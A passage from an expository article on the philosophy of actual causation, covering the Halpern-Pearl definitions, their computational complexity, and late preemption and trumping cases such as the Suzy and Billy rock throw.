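An election case from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood supports the same conclusion. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each vote for A is a cause of A's victory and the votes for B are not. Now add a third candidate, C, who receives no votes. Suppose eight of A's voters had chosen C, giving A nine votes, B two and C eight. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied at nine, so in this scenario A's victory depends on that person's vote for B. Adding C therefore makes the two votes for B causes of A's victory under the original and updated definitions, but not under the modified definition. The modified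 definition also gives a more natural verdict on a case discussed in a later section, in which someone adds an antidote to unpoisoned coffee.

### How the verdicts are related

Halpern proves that if a single event is a but-for cause, it is a cause under all three definitions. If we leave W empty, AC2(a) and the modified AC2 reduce to the but-for test, and AC2(b) holds because setting variables to values they already have changes nothing.

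Halpern also proves that if an event is part of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause by itself under the other two. Those two definitions allow contingencies that set variables to non-actual values, and the proof uses this. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ together are a cause under the modified definition, with some other variables frozen at their actual values. To show that X₁ alone is a cause under the original definition, we move X₂ into the contingency at its changed value. Changing X₁ then removes the effect, so AC2(a) holds.

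AC2(b) requires the effect to occur when X₁ has its actual value. If the effect did not occur, then changing X₂ alone, with X₁ frozen, would have removed it, so X₂ would have been a cause by itself and the pair would not have been minimal. The same reasoning covers the subsets in both versions of AC2(b). In the example of the two arsonists, the matches are jointly a cause under the modified definition, while each is a cause by itself under the other two.

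Any part of a cause under the updated definition is likewise a cause under the original one. So the original definition recognises the most causes and the modified one the fewest, even if we count parts of causes. The loaded gun and lamp examples show these differences. Loading the gun is a cause only under the original definition. The odd switch is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but it is not even part of a cause under the modified one.

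The definitions also differ on how many events a cause can contain. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the original definition a cause is always a single event. For the two-event case, suppose X₁ and X₂ together satisfy AC2. Move X₂ into the contingency at its changed value and test X₁ alone. If X₁ satisfies AC2, the pair was not minimal. If X₁ fails AC2(b), then the effect is absent when X₁ has its actual value, X₂ has its changed value and certain variables in Z have their actual values. Add X₁ and those variables to the contingency at their actual values, and X₂ satisfies AC2 alone, so again the pair was not minimal.

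Halpern and Pearl wrote in 2005 that the result also held for the updated definition, but Halpern showed in 2008 that a cause under that definition can contain several events. Such causes are common under the modified definition, and the two matches are an example.

The single-event result also requires finitely many endogenous variables. Suppose Y = 1 exactly when infinitely many of the variables X₁, X₂, X₃, … equal 1, and all of them do. No finite set of these events is a cause, because making Y depend on it means setting all but finitely many of the other variables to 0, and then Y = 0 whatever values the variables in the set take. An infinite set passes AC2, but so does the same set with one event removed, so no infinite set is minimal, as AC3 requires. Halpern and Pearl suggest relaxing AC3 for such models, but say they have too little experience with the relaxed version to be confident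 in it.

### The cost of checking

How hard it is to decide whether X = x is a cause also depends on the definition. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by difficulty. A problem is in NP if a correct "yes" always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if a correct "no" does. The classes Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are one level higher. Checking a proposed proof of "yes" for a problem in Σ₂ᴾ can itself be a co-NP problem, and so can checking a proposed proof of "no" for a problem in Π₂ᴾ. A problem in D₁ᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and a problem in D₂ᴾ combines a Σ₂ᴾ question with a Π₂ᴾ question. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

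| Definition | Checking AC2 | Checking AC3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | nothing to check | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Causation is easier to check under the modified definition because a witness is easy to verify. Given the variables to freeze and the new value of the cause, a computer solves the equations once and checks whether the effect still occurs. Under the original definition, it must also check AC2(b) for every subset of Z. For single events, AC3 holds automatically, and deciding causation under the modified definition is NP-complete. Caltais and colleagues note that the original version is also NP-complete if every variable has only two values.

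Halpern's proof that the modified test is still hard shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which variables to freeze. The proof uses the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables X₁ to Xₙ makes a given logical formula true. In the model, the context sets X₀, each Xᵢ copies X₀, and Y = 1 exactly when X₀ = 1 and the formula is true. In the context where X₀ = 0, every variable is 0. Setting X₀ to 1 turns every copy to 1 except those frozen at 0, so choosing which copies to freeze is the same as choosing an assignment, and with twenty copies there are about a million choices. X₀ = 0 is therefore a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

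Checking for causes can be much easier in restricted models. Caltais and colleagues study fault trees, which engineers use to show how component failures combine through "and" and "or" gates to make a system fail. Under the modified definition, a set of component failures is a cause if undoing them all would have prevented the system failure and undoing fewer of them would not. Undoing a component failure can never make the system fail, so a set can be checked by undoing all its failures and then restoring each one while the others stay undone. This works because fault trees have no inhibiting connections, but without such connections they cannot represent one process cutting off another.

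For models in general, programs have used solvers for logical and integer problems to find exact answers, but only when every variable has two values and the equations are known. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) gives up exactness to cover more cases. Its basic method, a beam search, starts by changing one variable at a time. It keeps a fixed number of the most promising interventions and extends each by changing or freezing one more variable. When an intervention removes the effect, the changed variables are a candidate cause and the frozen ones are its witness. The method needs only a simulator, or some other way to find out whether the effect would occur under a given intervention, and a score for how close an intervention comes to preventing the effect.

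Another algorithm works backwards from the effect through its parents in the causal graph, and it was more efficient in most of Reyd and colleagues' tests. They prove that it finds every cause if the search at each step is exhaustive, but it can miss some with beam search. The score is another weak point, because someone has to design it for each new problem and Reyd and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

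## What must a model contain to get late preemption right?

In Ned Hall's version of the rock-throwing case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle instead of a window, and both throws are perfectly accurate. By the time Billy's rock reaches the spot, Suzy's has left only "flying shards of glass" there (Lewis 2000, *Causation As Influence*). Lewis had named such cases "late preemption" but came to prefer "late cutting", because the effect itself cuts off the last steps of the backup process.

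The simplest model, like the one for the window, has variables only for the two throws, ST and BT, and for the bottle's shattering, BS, with the equation BS = max(ST, BT). The two throws play the same role in this model, so under any definition that depends only on the model, either both are causes or neither is.

The Halpern-Pearl definitions give the same verdicts here as for the two arsonists. Each throw is a cause under the original and updated definitions, while only the pair of throws is a cause under the modified definition. These verdicts are reasonable for two rocks that land at the same instant, but not for Hall's story, in which Suzy's rock arrives first. Rewriting AC2 would not help, because the model omits the order of arrival.

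### Adding the hits

Halpern and Pearl add two variables. SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The table gives the values after the relevant interventions.

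| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST and BT to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw still fails the but-for test, as the second row shows, but it is a cause under the original and updated definitions. We can show this by putting only BT in W and setting it to 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she does not, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) also holds, because when Suzy throws and Billy does not, SH, BH and BS already have their actual values, and returning any of them to those values changes nothing. The updated clause also requires the bottle to shatter when BT keeps its actual value, which it does, since that is the actual situation.

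The same move fails for Billy because it violates AC2(b). Setting ST to 0 satisfies AC2(a), since the bottle then shatters exactly when he throws. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when we return BH, which is in Z, to its actual value of 0. In that case Billy throws, Suzy does not, neither rock hits, and the bottle survives, as in the last row of the table.

Halpern and Hitchcock leave the reader to check the other ways of dividing the variables. The argument that ruled out the backup cell A in the early preemption network works for all of them, with SH in place of D and BH in place of B. If the bottle survives when Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock cannot have hit it. Billy's throw could then shatter the bottle only through BH, and holding BH at 0 prevents that.

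The modified definition is much easier to apply. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives when we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0. Billy's throw is not a cause because, whichever variables we freeze, ST and SH stay at 1 when he doesn't throw, so the bottle still shatters. We have no second clause to check, and because the definition allows only actual values, we need not search for a non-actual setting that might make Billy's throw a cause.

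All three definitions reach the expected verdicts, but they use the last row of the table for different ones. The modified definition uses it to count Suzy's throw as a cause. The original and updated definitions can count her throw as a cause by supposing that Billy did not throw, and need the last row only to exclude Billy's throw. All three therefore need a model that allows for a situation in which Billy throws accurately, Suzy does not throw, and the bottle survives. Hall's objection, discussed below, concerns that situation.

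The refined model differs from the early preemption network only in that SH, rather than C, inhibits the backup process. This difference is enough to make Lewis's 1973 account, which relies on chains of dependence, fail. In the network, E depended on D because C still kept B from firing when D was silenced. In the refined model, if we set SH to 0 while Suzy still throws, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. The shattering depends on neither SH nor BH, so no chain of dependences connects it to Suzy's throw. Holding BH fixed at 0 makes the shattering depend on her throw whether or not there is such a chain.

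### A variable that differs with the cause

Halpern and Pearl conclude from the example that, to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. Here that variable is BH, which is 0 if Suzy's rock broke the bottle and 1 if Billy's did. They compare it to the evidence in a murder trial with two gunmen. A lawyer might show that the first gunman fired the fatal shot by proving that the bullet entered from the left, when the second gunman's would have entered from the right. The time of death could also serve as evidence, but the evidence need not concern timing.

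Adding variables helps only if the model also has the right equation. Suppose we include SH and BH but write BH = BT, so that Billy's rock hits whenever he throws. The model is again symmetrical between the children, and it describes two rocks that strike together. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish the three-variable model from the refined one by the paths through their graphs. The three-variable model has two paths to the bottle, one from each throw. The refined model has a third, from Suzy's throw through SH and BH to the bottle. In the forest fire, by contrast, adding a small brush fire between the match and the main blaze would still leave only two paths.

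Adding a variable that only records whose rock hit is not enough. Halpern and Hitchcock consider replacing SH and BH with a single variable H, equal to 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. H satisfies the moral, since its value depends on whose rock broke the bottle. But no contingency makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, because one of the rocks hits whatever value H takes. The model cannot represent cases where neither rock hits or both do. A model must therefore also let us intervene on each hit separately.

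### Is the answer built in?

Halpern and Pearl also discuss a shortcut that keeps the original three variables and gives BS three values. BS is 0 if the bottle does not shatter, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it, and 2 if Billy's rock does. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of BS = 1, since without it BS would have been 2. Billy's throw is not a cause of BS = 1 under any of the definitions. They concede that this solves the problem "to some extent" but say it "borders on cheating", because whoever assigns the value must already know which rock was the cause.

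The shortcut also fails to answer the original question, which was what caused the bottle to shatter. It instead identifies a cause of the bottle's being shattered by Suzy's rock. In this model, the bottle's shattering is "BS = 1 or BS = 2", which holds exactly when somebody throws, so Suzy's and Billy's throws are interchangeable again. Under the original and updated definitions, each throw is a cause of the shattering, and under the modified definition only the pair is.

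Halpern and Pearl themselves raise a similar objection to SH and BH. They remark that the shattering of the bottle, not the impact of Suzy's rock, stops Billy's rock from hitting. In the equation for BH, SH only stands in for the shattering.

However, writing the equation literally, as BH = min(BT, 1 − BS), does not work. It makes the model cyclic, because BS depends on BH and BH on BS. When both children throw, the equations still have a solution, with SH = 1, BS = 1 and BH = 0. But when only Billy throws, SH = 0, so BS = BH and BH = 1 − BS, and no values satisfy both. The equations conflict because BS has to represent both the intact bottle before Billy's rock hits and the broken bottle afterward. Halpern and Pearl's full solution, covered in the next section, gives the bottle a separate variable at each moment. That version yields the same verdicts without a variable that records whose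 rock hit.

The charge also seems weaker against the simpler model than against the three-valued BS. The equation for BH includes no judgement about what caused the shattering. It applies unchanged when only Billy throws, in which case his throw is a but-for cause of the shattering. Someone with a fast enough camera could establish the values of SH and BH without any opinion about causation.

The equations do contain the assumption that Suzy's rock will arrive first if both children throw. Halpern replies that the model need not fix this, since the context can determine who hits first. In a context where Billy is faster, the arrow between the two hits runs from BH to SH. The modeler still has to include some fact about the order of events, but the story supplies that fact.

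The rest of the charge concerns the choice of variables. A modeller does include BH because she already thinks that the hits are what matter, just as the lawyer calls the pathologist because she already thinks that the medical evidence matters. The modeller can use the definition to work out what follows from the details in her model, but not to discover which details are relevant.

### What "does not hit" means

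In a 2007 paper, Hall objected that the refined model uses BH = 0, the value for Billy's rock not hitting, to cover two different situations. In one, no rock reaches the spot, perhaps because Billy did not throw or someone caught his rock in the air. In the other, his rock flies accurately to the spot, but the bottle has already shattered.

Billy's rock actually passed through the space where the shattered bottle used to be, but the tests need BH = 0 to mean that something stopped his rock on its way. In the last row of the table, we hold BH at 0, suppose that Suzy did not throw, and read off from BS = max(SH, BH) that the bottle survives. That is right if something stopped Billy's rock. But if BH = 0 still means that his rock passed through where a shattered bottle used to be, then the bottle did shatter, even though Suzy's rock did not do it. The equations for BH and BS therefore use different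 meanings of BH = 0.

The objection is most serious for the modified definition, whose main attraction is that it allows only contingencies that actually occurred. Here it seems to keep only the number 0, while the state of affairs that 0 represents changes. The original and updated definitions also allow non-actual contingencies, but they too rely on returning BH to its "actual" value to show that Billy's throw is not a cause.

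Hall's point suggests a variable with three values: 0 if Billy's rock never reaches the spot, 1 if it hits the intact bottle, and 2 if it reaches the spot when no bottle is there. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same kind of repair in a different case. A homeowner's stuck door opens only to a solid push, so a two-valued variable for whether he gives one is enough to model the door. If any push also sets off an alarm, the model must distinguish a gentle push from no push. Two states can share a value only if no other variable in the model depends on the difference between them.

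With the third value added, the actual value for Billy's rock is 2. The verdict then depends on one entry in the equation for BS, the one specifying whether the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock does not hit and Billy's meets no bottle.

| Entry for BS in that situation | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the bottle is whole) | a cause under all three definitions | not a cause |
| 1 (the bottle has shattered) | a cause under the original and updated definitions, part of a cause under the modified | the same as Suzy's |

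If the entry is 1, the refined model is no better than the three-variable one. Under the modified definition, freezing the new variable at 2 no longer keeps the bottle from shattering when Suzy does not throw. Under the other two definitions, returning it to 2 no longer counts against Billy's throw being a cause. Both entries are possible, since the bottle could be missing because it shattered in some other way or because somebody lifted it off the wall just in time. The three-valued variable does not specify which, so it makes the ambiguity explicit without removing it.

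A defender of the refined model can reply that holding BH at 0 means replacing one equation and leaving the others alone. We then imagine that Billy's rock fails to hit for some reason that does not itself affect the bottle, such as a gust of wind or an outstretched hand. On this reading, BH = 0 means only that Billy's rock does not hit the bottle, and the equation for BS is true of that case. The reply is a sound defence of the equations, but it makes the modified definition somewhat less simple, because the fact held fixed is now the absence of an impact and excludes the reason for it.

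Freezing thin facts can also give counterintuitive verdicts. If we may suppose that Billy's rock vanishes in mid-flight, it seems we may suppose the same of a train. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the two tracks rejoin before the station. Most people would deny that throwing the switch caused the train to arrive. But suppose the model has one variable for whether the train is on the left track and another for whether it is on the right. The train was not on the right track, so we freeze that fact and suppose that the engineer left the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the modified definition counts throwing the switch as a cause.

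Halpern and Hitchcock would reject those variables because a train cannot be on both tracks at once, so the two are not independent. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked. Neither track was blocked, and if we hold that fact fixed, the train arrives whichever way the switch is set, so the modified definition no longer counts the switch as a cause. This verdict is right, but the reason for it does not quite meet the challenge. The test requires a train on neither track, which is no more impossible than two rocks that both miss. The cases seem to differ in whether it is natural to hold fixed a backup's failure to arrive, and the equations do not determine that.

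Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, replied to Hall's critique and gave six counterexamples to the theory Hall proposed as an alternative to structural-equation accounts. These counterexamples do not remove the ambiguity in BH, so Hall could be wrong about his own theory and still be right about the rock-throwing example.

Late preemption may be hard to model partly because the effect is irreversible. *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation* points out that nobody can "unthrow" Suzy's rock and so restore the bottle, and argues that we should not model such cases in a framework that assumes reversible causes. With a lamp that stays lit only while someone holds down a button, a late backup can become a cause. If Suzy presses her button first and Billy presses his a moment later, both are then keeping the lamp on, and together they overdetermine the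 effect. Billy's rock cannot become a second cause in this way, because a broken bottle stays broken. The refined model represents this with the term 1 − SH in the equation for BH.

In *The metaphysics of causal models*, Handfield, Twardy and colleagues avoid the troublesome situation by requiring each arrow in a model to correspond to a possible causal process. They draw on theories by Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe that identify causation with physical processes. When events on one path make the process on another physically impossible, they remove the second path's arrow. Billy's rock cannot shatter the bottle once Suzy's has, so they remove the arrow from his throw to the shattering. In the remaining model, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so even the but-for test gives the right answer.

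Nobody has to imagine a rock that mysteriously fails to arrive, but before applying any test, a modeller must judge which process the actual events made impossible. That judgement supplies the information that BH carried.

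## Does it matter when things happen?

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Several philosophers have tried to use this delay to solve late preemption without holding any variables fixed.

The simplest attempt is to describe the effect more finely. Without Suzy's throw there would still have been a shattering, but arguably a different one, so the shattering that actually happened depended on her throw and not on Billy's. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. If shatterings are very fragile, the but-for test gives the right answer. Lewis thought this solution was sometimes enough. For example, the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but that would have been a different death.

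The bottle is a harder case, because Billy's rock would have produced almost the same shattering at almost the same time, and we normally allow that an event could have happened slightly later. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance, or that they should have cancelled it and put on another later, and mean the same thing. Lewis concluded that ordinary usage does not settle how fragile an event is. Treating events as very fragile also gives them too many causes. If poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the exact time of death and so counts as a cause of it. Billy's throw would also count as a cause of the shattering, because his rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's.

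*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) still uses this idea. In its example, one assassin shoots a victim and another shoots several moments later. The paper models the effect as an early death, which only the first shot causes. It argues that nobody would regard an immediate death and a death in 100 years as the same event. That is true, but it is much less clear that deaths several moments apart are different events, and we can still ask what caused the death, whenever it happened.

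Lewis's other 1986 proposal kept the effect as it was and compared the actual case with a simpler one, in which Suzy throws in just the same way, under the same laws of nature, but Billy and his rock are absent. In the simpler case, the shattering depends on her throw. The chain of events from her throw to the shattering is nearly identical in the two cases, and Lewis thought that whether a chain is causal should not depend on what goes on around it. He concluded that the actual chain is causal too, and said that the shattering "quasi-depends" on her throw. The original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions do something similar when they set Billy's throw to 0, but without using a notion of similarity between chains. Lewis gave up quasi-dependence because of trumping cases, described below, in which the backup's chain also runs to completion.

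### Hastening and influence

L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 that an event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. This definition takes the delay into account without treating the event as fragile. It counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering because only hers made the shattering happen sooner.

On this proposal, an event that hastens an effect is a cause, but an event that delays it is not. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis found this asymmetry arbitrary and replaced "later" with "at a different time", a change he reports Paul also favoured. Neither wording helps if the backup would have produced the effect at exactly the same moment. Stephen Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* mentions a "smart rock" as an example of this kind of late preemption.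 We might imagine that Billy's rock would have sped up if Suzy had not thrown hers. Her throw would then make no difference to when the shattering happened, but it would still be the cause. Freezing does not compare times, so it still gives the right answer if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit.

Lewis then asked why time should be special. On his final account, C influences E if a substantial range of small changes to C would have affected whether, when or how E occurred. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis could accept that Billy's rock has some influence through gravity but hold that Suzy's has far more.

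Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Against its necessity, he describes a case in which Pam electrocutes Vic by pressing a button. Her pressing it has no influence on his death when the mechanism works the same way however someone presses the button and a backup would have killed him if nobody had. A detective would still explain the death by what Pam did, and a judge would blame her. Lewis had allowed for some causes without direct influence by linking steps of influence into a chain, as he had linked steps of dependence in 1973. His account therefore still needs a chain when a backup is perfect, and chains are hardest to find in late preemption.

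### The April rains

Structural-equation accounts can avoid deciding whether a delayed event is a new event, because the modeller states which effect is in question. Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain falls in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. Lightning sets the forest alight in June, but without the rain the forest would have burned in May. Bennett rejected the claim that the rain caused the forest fire, since the rain only delayed a fire.

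The model has a variable for the rain, a four-valued variable for the storms, and a variable F for the fire. F is 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. The forest can burn only once.

| Storms | With April rain | Without April rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | no fire | no fire |
| May only | no fire | May fire |
| June only | June fire | June fire |
| May and June (actual) | June fire | May fire |

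The rain is a but-for cause of the June fire, F = 2, because without it F would have been 1. It is not a cause of "F = 1 or F = 2", which means that there was a fire at some time, because no row has a fire when it rains and no fire when it does not. The storms are a cause of both the June fire and there being a fire at some time.

So the rain caused the June fire but did not cause the fire, even though a June fire is a fire. Halpern and Pearl think that Lewis overlooked this distinction when he defended the transitivity of causation. He discussed contests in which Black makes a move, Red counters it and Red wins. Black's move caused Red to win in one way rather than another, and Lewis inferred that it caused Red to win. The same inference would make the rain a cause of the fire. Halpern and Pearl can also express the contrast directly by changing AC2(a) to require that a specific alternative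 occurs, not merely that the effect doesn't. Under this condition, the rain caused a fire in June as opposed to one in May.

Stating the effect this way explains what caused the bottle to shatter early, but it does not solve the case of Suzy and Billy, because people also judge that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter at all.

### A variable for each moment

Halpern and Pearl's fuller model of the rocks gives the bottle a separate variable at each moment. Let Tᵢ = 1 if someone throws at time i, Hᵢ = 1 if a rock hits the bottle at time i, and BSᵢ = 1 if the bottle is in a shattered state at time i. The bottle starts whole, so BS₀ = 0. Two equations hold at every time:

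- Hᵢ = Tᵢ ∧ ¬BSᵢ₋₁
- BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hᵢ

A rock hits if someone throws it and the bottle was still whole a moment before. The bottle is in a shattered state if it already was or if a rock has just hit it. In the story, Suzy throws at time 1, Billy throws at time 2 and nobody throws at time 3, when someone finds the broken bottle. The equations become:

- H₁ = ST and BS₁ = H₁
- H₂ = BT ∧ ¬BS₁ and BS₂ = BS₁ ∨ H₂
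- H₃ = T₃ ∧ ¬BS₂ and BS₃ = BS₂ ∨ H₃

With ST = BT = 1 and T₃ = 0, we can solve them in order.

| Intervention | H₁ | BS₁ | H₂ | BS₂ | BS₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 and freeze H₂ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that Suzy's throw is a cause of BS₃ = 1 under the modified definition. Billy's throw is not, because removing it changes none of the other variables, no matter which of them we freeze. The original and updated definitions give the same results, for the same reasons as in the untimed model, with H₂ in place of BH.

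The timed model answers part of the complaint that the untimed model had its answer built in, because the same two equations would apply if Billy had thrown first. The bottle's state at time 1 now stops Billy's rock from hitting at time 2, and the model has no cycle because the bottle's states at the two times are separate variables. But Hall's objection still applies, because the last row still requires Billy's accurate throw to miss an intact bottle.

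Suzy's throw did not hasten, delay or alter BS₃ = 1, since the bottle would have been just as broken at time 3 without it. Halpern and Pearl suppose that Joe cannot drink his chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night. His disappointment would have come at the same time and in the same way whoever had broken the bottle, but Suzy's throw caused it. They conclude that hastening cannot be the basic principle of causation. A defender of hastening could answer that her throw hastened the shattering, and that Joe could have had his drink if the bottle had never shattered. The smart rock is a better counterexample, because in that case the throw does not hasten the shattering either.

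Lewis's original appeal to chains of dependence also fails here. BS₃ depends on BS₂, but BS₂ depends on neither BS₁ nor H₂, so no chain connects Suzy's throw to BS₃.

Time-stamps create a problem that Hitchcock pointed out to Halpern and Pearl. Suppose that a noise makes Suzy delay her throw slightly, so that her rock hits at time 1.5, still ahead of Billy's. The noise should be a cause of the bottle's breaking at time 1.5 but not of its being broken at time 3. But we can hold fixed the actual facts that the bottle was whole at time 1 and that Billy's rock did not hit at time 2. If we then remove the noise, Suzy's rock hits at time 1, but the bottle doesn't break because we are holding it whole. No rock arrives at time 1.5, so the bottle survives. The noise therefore counts as a cause of the bottle's being broken at time 3 under all three definitions.

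Halpern and Pearl respond by letting the modeller list the allowable settings of the variables and exclude any in which a rock hits the bottle at time 1 and leaves it whole. This does not seem to be enough, because we can instead hold fixed the fact that no rock hit at time 1. Without the noise, Suzy then throws on time and misses, Billy misses too, and the bottle survives with no rock bouncing off it. A modeller could exclude accurate throws that miss, but all three definitions need Billy to miss in this way to distinguish his throw from Suzy's, so the modeller would have to forbid her miss and allow his. The April rain avoids the problem because the June storm comes whether or not it rained, while Suzy's late rock arrives only because of the noise.

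Modellers don't have to use time-stamped variables. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers Batman, who dies of a heart attack before a cannonball can kill him. The paper models this with a variable that equals 1 only if the cannonball hits while his heart is still beating, and mentions time-stamped variables as an alternative.

### When nothing is cut off

In all the cases so far, something interrupts the backup. Schaffer argued in 2000 that preemption does not require an interruption, and he called cases without one "trumping." In an example he took from Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. The soldiers always obey the superior officer if the orders conflict, so Schaffer and Lewis judge that the major's order caused the advance and the sergeant's did not.

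Timing cannot support the judgement that the major's order, and not the sergeant's, caused the soldiers to advance. If either officer had been silent, they would have advanced at the same moment and in the same manner. Quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause, because the chain from that order to the advance runs to completion just as it would have if the major had said nothing, and in that case the advance would have depended on the order. The influence account does better. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but they would still have advanced if only the sergeant had changed his order.

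Halpern and Pearl are less sure that the major's order alone causes the advance. In their simplest model, M is the major's order and S the sergeant's. Each is 1 for "advance", −1 for "retreat" and 0 for silence. The soldiers' action A equals M unless M = 0, in which case it equals S. When both officers order an advance, both orders are causes under the updated definition, since A depends on S if the major is silent. The major's order is also a strong cause, because it guarantees an advance whatever the sergeant does.

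The modified definition, published a decade later, gives Schaffer's verdict with the same model. Changing M to −1 makes the soldiers retreat, so the major's order is a but-for cause. While M stays at 1, the soldiers' action does not depend on S. This result requires "retreat" to be a possible order. If an officer can only order an advance or stay silent, the equation reduces to A = max(M, S), the same as for the two arsonists.

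To get Schaffer's verdict from the updated definition, Halpern and Pearl add a variable SE for the sergeant's effective order, which equals S if the major is silent and 0 otherwise. The soldiers' action A now equals M if M ≠ 0 and SE otherwise. The sergeant's order fails AC2(b), because if we silence the major and return SE to its actual value of 0, the soldiers do nothing.

| Model | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
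|---|---|---|
| Orders are "advance" or silence | each order is a cause | only the pair is a cause |
| "Retreat" is also possible | each order is a cause | only the major's order |
| SE added | only the major's order | only the major's order |

Adding SE turns trumping into an ordinary case of cutting, as if the major's voice had placed a block in each soldier's brain. Lewis accepted that soldiers might work this way but thought it equally possible that no such block exists. Halpern and Pearl reply that one cannot discuss trumping without specifying how it happens. The soldiers might instead check whether the orders conflict and, if not, attend to the sergeant because his dialect is clearer, in which case the sergeant's order would be the cause. This reply is convincing for soldiers because their attention has some structure to discover.

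Adding variables is less convincing for Schaffer's other example, in which a law of magic makes the first spell cast on any day take effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each spell is effective, like those for the hits. But magic need not involve any intermediate process, so these variables may represent nothing beyond the law itself.

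### Reading causes off a history

Some computer scientists make the order of events part of the framework instead of representing it with variables. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which a history is a sequence of actions that can change what is true. On Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance's 2021 definition, the primary cause of an effect is the action that turned it from false to true, if no later action in the history undid it. If the history lists the impact of Suzy's rock and then the arrival of Billy's, the impact of Suzy's rock is the primary cause, because the arrival of Billy's changes nothing. We can reach this verdict without considering a contingency.

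Earlier actions count as indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible. Suppose a power plant's cooling system fails, an engineer repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the loss of cooling, but the first failure and the repair also count as causes, since a failed system cannot fail again until it is repaired. Few people would say the repair caused the loss of cooling, so this definition seems too broad.

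An effect can also appear some time after the action responsible for it. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends the approach to quantities that change continuously. In the paper's example, a reactor core starts at −50 degrees. It heats by 35 degrees a second if its pipe has ruptured, by 55 if its cooling has failed, and by 100 if both have happened.

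| Second | Action | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | the cooling fails | 300 |
| 20 | someone measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that was the measurement, which had no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the conditions that were heating the core at that moment, then for the action that produced them. The combination of a ruptured pipe and failed cooling began at second 15 with the cooling failure, so that failure is the primary cause.

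They check the verdict with a modified but-for test. They replace the cause with an action that does nothing, and if another action then becomes the primary cause, they replace that too, continuing until no primary cause is left. Without the cooling failure, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by second 26, so one replacement is enough. If nobody had repaired the pipe until second 40, however, the rupture alone would have taken the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, so the test would have to replace the rupture as well. The rupture would then be a preempted cause that happened before the actual one, which is possible only when some effects are delayed.

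Khan and colleagues prove that when this procedure ends, either the effect no longer occurs or the remaining sequence of actions is impossible, as long as nothing was already driving the change at the start. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence for their definition, since a rule that always counted the last action in the history as the cause would meet the same condition.

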